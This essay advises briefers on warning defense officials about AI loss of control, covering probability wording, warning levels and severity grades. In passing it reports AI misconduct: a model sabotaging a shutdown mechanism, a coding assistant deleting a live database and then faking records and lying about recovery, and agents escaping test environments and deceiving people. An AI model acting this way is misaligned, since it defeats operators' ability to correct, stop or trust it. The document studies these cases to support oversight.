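A briefer can describe an AI agent exceeding its permissions on a military network, give the likelihood as a number, and ask for a decision that the official can make. The briefing should also cover the worst case, in a separate passage. This advice is based on the history of climate change in defense planning, experiments on national security officials, and a study of warnings about wars. No published experiment seems to have tested different briefings about AI loss of control on defense officials, so a briefer should watch for signs that the advice is failing.

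| Choice | Best-supported option | Support | Risk | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm to lead with | An agent that exceeds its permissions on a military network | Climate planning advanced through bases and readiness | Officials see only a computer security problem | The request goes to the IT office and no commander hears of it |
| Who speaks | A trusted insider who knows AI, backed by an independent outsider | Study of war warnings, climate experiments | The outsider's funding or politics becomes the story | People ask more about the speaker than about the evidence |
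| How severe a scenario to use | A serious incident that operators can still contain, with the worst case stated separately | Reception of climate scenarios | Planners prepare only for the milder case | Every plan assumes that someone can switch the system off |
| How to state likelihood | A numerical range, with the confidence behind it | Experiments on officials | The number looks firmer than it is | People repeat the number without the event or the deadline |
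| What to ask for | One step the official can order now | Climate directives, advice to warners | A study takes the place of action | The study arrives and nobody's permissions, duties or budget change |
| Which words to avoid | "Rogue", "takeover" and "superintelligence", unless the evidence concerns them | Mostly judgment | Mild words hide the warning | Officials cannot say afterward what the warning was |

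### What made warnings of war persuasive

After a war or massacre, journalists often report that officials ignored clear warnings. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) examined this claim for Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe dealt with warnings from their own analysts and diplomats, and from journalists and aid groups. The opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, asks when a warning gets officials to pay more attention, change their minds and prepare to act.

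The closing chapter *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019) finds that earlier researchers counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. It says that most analysts' reports were not clearly presented as warnings, or that the warning was heavily hedged or buried in routine reporting. A writer who is afraid of sounding alarmist can easily make the same mistake, for example by telling an official on page nine that agent behavior "merits continued attention," which does not amount to a warning.

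Meyer and colleagues concluded that six factors mattered most:

- how hard the particular case was to diagnose
- how much was politically at stake
- the abilities and credibility of the people warning from inside
- the involvement of a few highly capable and credible outsiders
- competition from other issues
- the policies that officials already favored

Someone briefing a security audience on AI can influence the two factors that relate to the people giving the warning, but can do little about the others. The Pentagon already favors adopting AI quickly, so the last factor would count against a general argument opposing military AI. It would not count against an argument for keeping AI agents under command, because commanders need that control to rely on the agents at all.

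Four conflicts are too few to show how much each factor matters. Diagnosis is probably even harder for AI, because officials had seen wars before, but nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape control.

*How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) advises warners to identify the most important officials, build relationships with them, and fit the content and timing of a warning to them. It also advises organizations that cannot credibly recommend a response to concentrate on high-quality reporting, which protects their credibility. A laboratory scientist who knows how an AI agent broke out of a test may know nothing about defense budgets. That scientist should report the escape well and leave the request for action to someone who knows which office can act on it.

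### The harm, the speaker and the words

A commander already has the authority to deal with an agent that uses access nobody gave it, just as with a flooded runway. The example also fits the worry among security professionals in the 2026 survey that military AI will outpace commanders. But network administrators deal with unauthorized access every day, so a briefer who opens with this example has to explain what is different about a capable agent. It may look for another way in after an administrator blocks the first, or hide what it has done.

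The insider can be a serving officer or civilian who runs AI systems and knows which decisions are coming up. The outsider can discuss failures that the institution would rather not publicize. This division of roles follows the war study and fits the climate experiments, in which subject expertise seemed to help. Both speakers should declare their financial ties at the start, before critics raise them.

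Even the phrase "loss of control" can confuse this audience. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked up how other fields use it. Defense documents apply it to an adversary seizing a weapon, to stolen information and to mishaps in air combat. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. Pilots and security officers may therefore agree that loss of control is serious while thinking of different things. The briefer needs to define the term in the first minute, stressing that it means operators can no longer stop the AI system or undo what it does.

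There is less evidence about which words to avoid. "Rogue" suggests a motive that the evidence may not show, and "superintelligence" put off at least one respondent to the 2026 survey. Milder words would probably not have saved the Pentagon's climate programs, and they do not protect a subject from officials who oppose it on principle. An official can check a statement like "the agent copied its files to an outside server", which is the best reason to prefer it to "the AI went rogue".

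### How to state a probability

Intelligence agencies often avoid stating probabilities as numbers for fear of making a guess look like a measurement. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers. The officials read invented proposals, such as a raid to free hostages, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others that the chance was 65 percent.

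Stating likelihood as a number instead of a word made officials more cautious about a hostage raid, the case Friedman and colleagues tested most. Among 199 officials who read only that proposal, average support for the raid was 5.33 with the word and 4.52 with the number, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Another 208 officials read three proposals, each in one of three versions. The number clearly lowered their support in only one of the nine combinations, the same version of the hostage raid, and its average effect was close to zero. Among 1,458 members of the public who read the same proposals, numbers lowered support by about half a point.

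A number is thus unlikely to rush officials into action. Their caution may be useful when they are deciding whether to give an agent control of a supply network, since a 10 percent chance that it will exceed its limits may make them hesitate. But they may also hesitate to pay for a safeguard and wait for more information. Since numbers seem to make officials more willing to gather information, a request for testing or reporting may be the easiest to win.

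Having officials produce the number themselves is riskier. In a second experiment, officials estimated the chances that statements about foreign policy were true. Friedman and colleagues found that using percentages instead of words made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones. A briefer should therefore bring an estimate and the reasoning behind it, instead of asking officials to guess.

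A later and much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), shows how overconfident this audience is. It draws on more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

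Officials made errors both when they believed a statement and when they doubted it, but they erred more when they believed it. An alarming story may therefore persuade them too easily, and the speaker will lose credibility if part of it turns out to be false. Friedman suggests that intelligence analysts should always consider several hypotheses. For an escaped AI agent, one hypothesis should be that somebody wrote the test instructions badly.

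Friedman also gave some officials an explanation, about two minutes long, of how overconfident earlier groups had been. He scored answers by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Officials who read the explanation averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not see it. Answering "50 percent" to every question, which takes no knowledge, would have scored 0.25, so even the officials who read the explanation did worse than that. They were answering a survey quickly, though, and may judge better when a real decision depends on it.

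Given these results, a briefer can use the 2026 survey's median estimate of 33 percent for AI escaping human control as good evidence of what security professionals think, but only as weak evidence of how likely the event is.

Probability words can mislead listeners. On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), "improbable" covers 20 to 45 percent. An analyst who followed it would have to call a 33 percent chance of losing control of AI improbable, and many listeners would stop worrying. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the scales of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence with scales based on evidence of what the terms mean to readers, and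 found that people understood the evidence-based scales better. Until agencies adopt better scales, the safest course is to print the range next to the word.

A probability also needs a separate statement of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser say in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) that analysts and decision makers often struggle with this distinction. We can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give an AI incident a 50 percent chance, but on almost no evidence, so one good report could move the estimate to 20 or 80 percent.

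### Indicators and warning levels

Intelligence agencies have a standard method, called indications and warning, for following threats that have not yet arrived. They list the signs of a threat in advance, watch for them, and tie them to warning levels. US analysts developed the method early in the Cold War to warn of missile launches and troop movements. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied it to AI loss of control, after four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

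The method distinguishes an indicator, which is a sign to look for, from an indication, which is evidence that the sign has appeared. "The system resists being shut down" is an indicator. An indication of it came in 2025, when the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The institute proposes seven indicators.

| Indicator | Meaning | What to watch for |
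|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The system secretly pursues other goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent records of its reasoning |
| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Behavior that changes with how easily a person can be influenced |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, or a return to old behavior after an update |
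| Unauthorized resource acquisition | It obtains access, tools or help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralization | It learned the wrong goal in training, and this shows only in new situations | Success on paper by harmful or unintended means |
| Model and behavior drift | It gradually becomes less reliable or less safe in use | Unlogged changes to the model |

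The warning levels run from 0 to 5:

| Level | Main tests |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency or skill |
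| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety measures |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

In the institute's *Q&A* (2026) on the report, co-author Ritika Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. That question is easier to remember than the full list of tests, and an official can ask it about any incident.

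The method suits the audience because security officials already use it, and it lets a briefer report that a danger has grown without claiming that a catastrophe is coming. But Cold War analysts knew what they were trying to predict and had studied earlier attacks, while nobody knows which signs would come before a loss of control, or whether any would. The institute also reports that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, so officials learn little from another sighting of one. They learn more if an indicator has become more frequent, spread to real use or appeared together with others.

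The institute took no position on the current level, but its report describes an incident in real use that puts the level at 2 or higher as of February 2026. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely said that nobody could restore the data.

### Where do the incidents of summer 2026 fall?

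Two careful analysts could place the agents' escapes from their test environments, disclosed in July and August 2026, at different levels.

| Question | Analyst who chooses Level 2 | Analyst who chooses Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Did they happen in real use? | Hardly, because they began as tests | Yes in effect, because the agents reached real systems |
| Do they form a pattern? | No, each developer made its own mistakes in setting up its tests | Yes, agents from several developers got out within weeks |
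| Did indicators appear together? | Unclear, because some tests asked the agents to hack | Yes, agents deceived people and used access beyond their limits |
| Is the problem growing? | Companies may only be disclosing more | The agents carried out attacks from start to finish without help |

Level 3 seems the better choice, though the case for it is not strong. The tests for the levels depend on where a behavior appeared, and an evaluation that reaches another company's computers is no longer controlled. But an analyst who learned that most of the agents had only followed badly written instructions could reasonably return to Level 2.

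A third analyst could argue for Level 4 from the wording alone. The institute joins the tests for that level with semicolons and "and/or", and does not say how many an incident must meet. If one is enough, the summer incidents qualify because there were victims and agents deceived people. But the 2025 coding assistant incident would also qualify, and the institute calls that one isolated and quickly contained. Verma's question about reversibility is more sensible to use. Operators appear to have regained control each time, which keeps the incidents below Level 4.

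A briefer should therefore report the level together with the judgment that decided it, for example "Level 3, because we count escapes from tests as real use". An official who disagrees can then dispute that judgment instead of rejecting the whole scale. The levels would also be more useful if each one triggered an action. The institute has promised further work on reducing the risk, but its scale does not specify who should do what at Level 3. A defense department could decide in advance that at Level 3 every command reviews what its agents can reach, and that at Level 4 it suspends any agents with access to outside networks.

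### Degrees of loss of control

An official who hears only about human extinction can reply that nothing like it has happened. Stix and colleagues offer a way around this by grading loss of control according to how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can still do it.
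- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

To find the boundaries, they read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic cost. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted that threshold for inflation. The line gives officials a familiar comparison, because the same assessment covered floods, hurricanes and earthquakes.

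The 12 scenarios range in cost from $30 billion to about $550 trillion, so all lie above the line. Four end in human extinction. The incidents reported in summer 2026, by contrast, seem to have been deviations. A briefer therefore has real events at the bottom of the scale and imagined ones from the middle up, but no well-described case just above the line. A detailed scenario costing a few billion dollars, such as an agent that disrupts military supply for several weeks, would fill that gap and probably be more useful to planners than another account of extinction.

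Stix and colleagues graded both the harm and the difficulty of stopping it with the same cost estimate, which is a flaw that matters for defense. Their graph cannot show an event that does little harm but is impossible to stop, such as an agent that only sends spam but that nobody can shut down. A briefer should state the harm and the difficulty of stopping it separately.

The researchers also warn that without an agreed definition, people may end up "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that cheats on a test could arguably meet that description, but it would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". It is safer to call a deviation that operators quickly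 corrected a containment failure, and to keep "loss of control" for deviations they could not correct.

### What exercises have shown

In a tabletop exercise, players talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two that included elements of loss of control, to test its working group's impression that policymakers knew little about the subject. It concluded that there was "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences. That gap is a reason to hold more exercises, but the finding does not show that players left with a better understanding or changed any plan.

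Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a scenario workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry considered five futures for 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a range from a stall in AI progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence. In two of the other scenarios, people could control superintelligence, which was held by competing powers in one and by a single power in the other.

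The workshop report's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including the possibility of superintelligence within five years. The two organizers wrote the report and note that it does not necessarily reflect every participant's views. Still, the workshop shows that officials will spend a day on an extreme scenario when it is one of several and nobody asks them to predict it. The organizers invited readers to ask only one question about the scenarios: "What if they occurred?" The 2008 war game on flooding in Bangladesh worked the same way.

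Neither organization reported comparing players with officials who had received an ordinary briefing. An organizer could do so at little expense by asking both groups, before the event and three months later, which safeguards they would pay for and which they had ordered. An exercise fails if players praise it but cannot name anything their office should change.

### A warning rewritten

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that a worried advocate might send to a defense official:

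> AI has already escaped. This summer, rogue systems broke out of the world's top laboratories, hacked their victims and conspired against their creators. Experts say there is a one in three chance that we lose control of AI completely within ten years. If the Pentagon does not act now, humanity may not survive.

Much of this has some basis, which makes the errors more damaging. "Escaped" suggests that the systems are still loose. The one in three is the 2026 survey's median, which may cover much milder events. "Act now" gives the reader nothing to sign. The same warning could go like this, with an invented probability:

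> **Warning: AI agents may exceed their permissions on department networks.** At least one AI agent on the department's networks will probably (55 to 80 percent) use unauthorized access within 12 months. Operators would probably contain it, but it could interrupt supply or expose data first. This judgment is based on disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and others in July and August 2026 that agents had left test environments and acted against outside systems. Our confidence is low to moderate because the disclosures differ in detail and badly written test instructions may explain part of the behavior. The indicator is unauthorized resource acquisition, in some cases with deception, which we rate at Level 3 of 5, or Level 2 if escapes from tests do not count as real use. We request an order for each command to list within 60 days every agent that can reach an outside network or change its own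 permissions, and to remove any access that the agent's task does not require.

The second version is longer but still fits on one page. The Dutch security think tank HCSS (2022) recommends this length for conflict alerts, along with simple visuals and a spoken warning to senior officials. The page's heading includes the word "warning" to distinguish it from routine reporting.

The requested decision draws on advice from Stix and colleagues, who argue that nobody yet understands well enough which model abilities or tendencies lead to loss of control. They advise officials to start with what they can already govern, which is where an agent works, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. Security staff have long given users only the access their jobs require, and the order extends this rule to agents. The order would be worth giving even if the probability of loss of control turned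 out to be much lower.

The order covers only the department's own agents. An advocate who wants more could next ask for contracts that require suppliers to report escapes. Putting both requests on one page would make it easier for an official to refuse the first because of the second.

### Does a moderate tone understate the danger?

Some people who warn about AI believe it could kill everyone, and they may regard the rewritten page as a kind of dishonesty because it describes a supply problem when its author fears extinction. If officials prepare only for the supply problem, the moderate tone will have helped cause the disaster.

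Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. The ten studies had 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. Participants were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning and when the risk was speculative, as an AI catastrophe is. A briefer's moderate tone may therefore reflect concern for their reputation more than the state of the evidence.

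The usual argument for alarm is that the stakes outweigh the uncertainty. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. This is an argument about how much risk to tolerate, not an estimate that the probability is 5 percent. It is reasonable, since officials prepare for less likely wars.

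However, an official cannot use this argument to decide what to do. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss multiplied by the reduction in the loss's probability. Stix and colleagues value human extinction at about $550 trillion. At that value, a precaution that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $550 million. Almost any proposal passes this test, including proposals that contradict each other, and nobody can measure a change of one in a million. The size of the worst case can justify looking for precautions, but officials have to choose between them using evidence about whether they work.

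The war study is evidence against vague warnings, but it does not show that frightening ones work better. A briefer can describe an extreme possibility calmly, as doctors do when they explain the risks of an operation.

A briefing has to include the worst case whenever the decision depends on it. An official choosing network-monitoring software doesn't need to think about extinction, but one deciding whether AI systems may design their own successors needs to know that some researchers fear it. So does an official making a decision that nobody could correct later. The institute points out that by Level 4 dangerous systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond, so waiting for clear proof could take too long. A briefer who expects a catastrophe should also say so when asked, because an official who discovers it later will wonder what else the briefing left out.

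The passage can be short, provided that it says who holds the view, how much they disagree and which decision it affects:

> Some AI researchers believe that a future system could permanently escape human control and cause human extinction. No reliable estimate of the probability exists. In a 2026 survey of 111 security professionals, most put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent. Nobody could reverse such an event, so any protection has to come beforehand. This matters for the department's pending decision about whether to fund AI systems that improve themselves without human approval.

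An outsider can often warn about loss of control more freely than a serving official. Caviola and colleagues suggest anonymous warning systems for experts, which would spare individuals the blame for a false alarm. But officials can't question anonymous experts, so any estimate pooled from them needs a named person who can explain it.

Officials who reject a warning should also have to give a reason. In *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019), Meyer argued that better warnings would make it possible to hold decision-makers accountable for rejecting trustworthy sources. This requires warnings specific enough to reject. It would be unfair to blame an official for ignoring "humanity may not survive", but one who refused to list the AI agents with outside access would have to explain that decision if one of the agents later escaped.

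Officials who hear the worst case may also take it as a reason to build the most powerful system before China does. The briefer can reduce this risk by asking for a safeguard immediately after stating the worst case, such as a shutdown mechanism that an AI agent cannot access.
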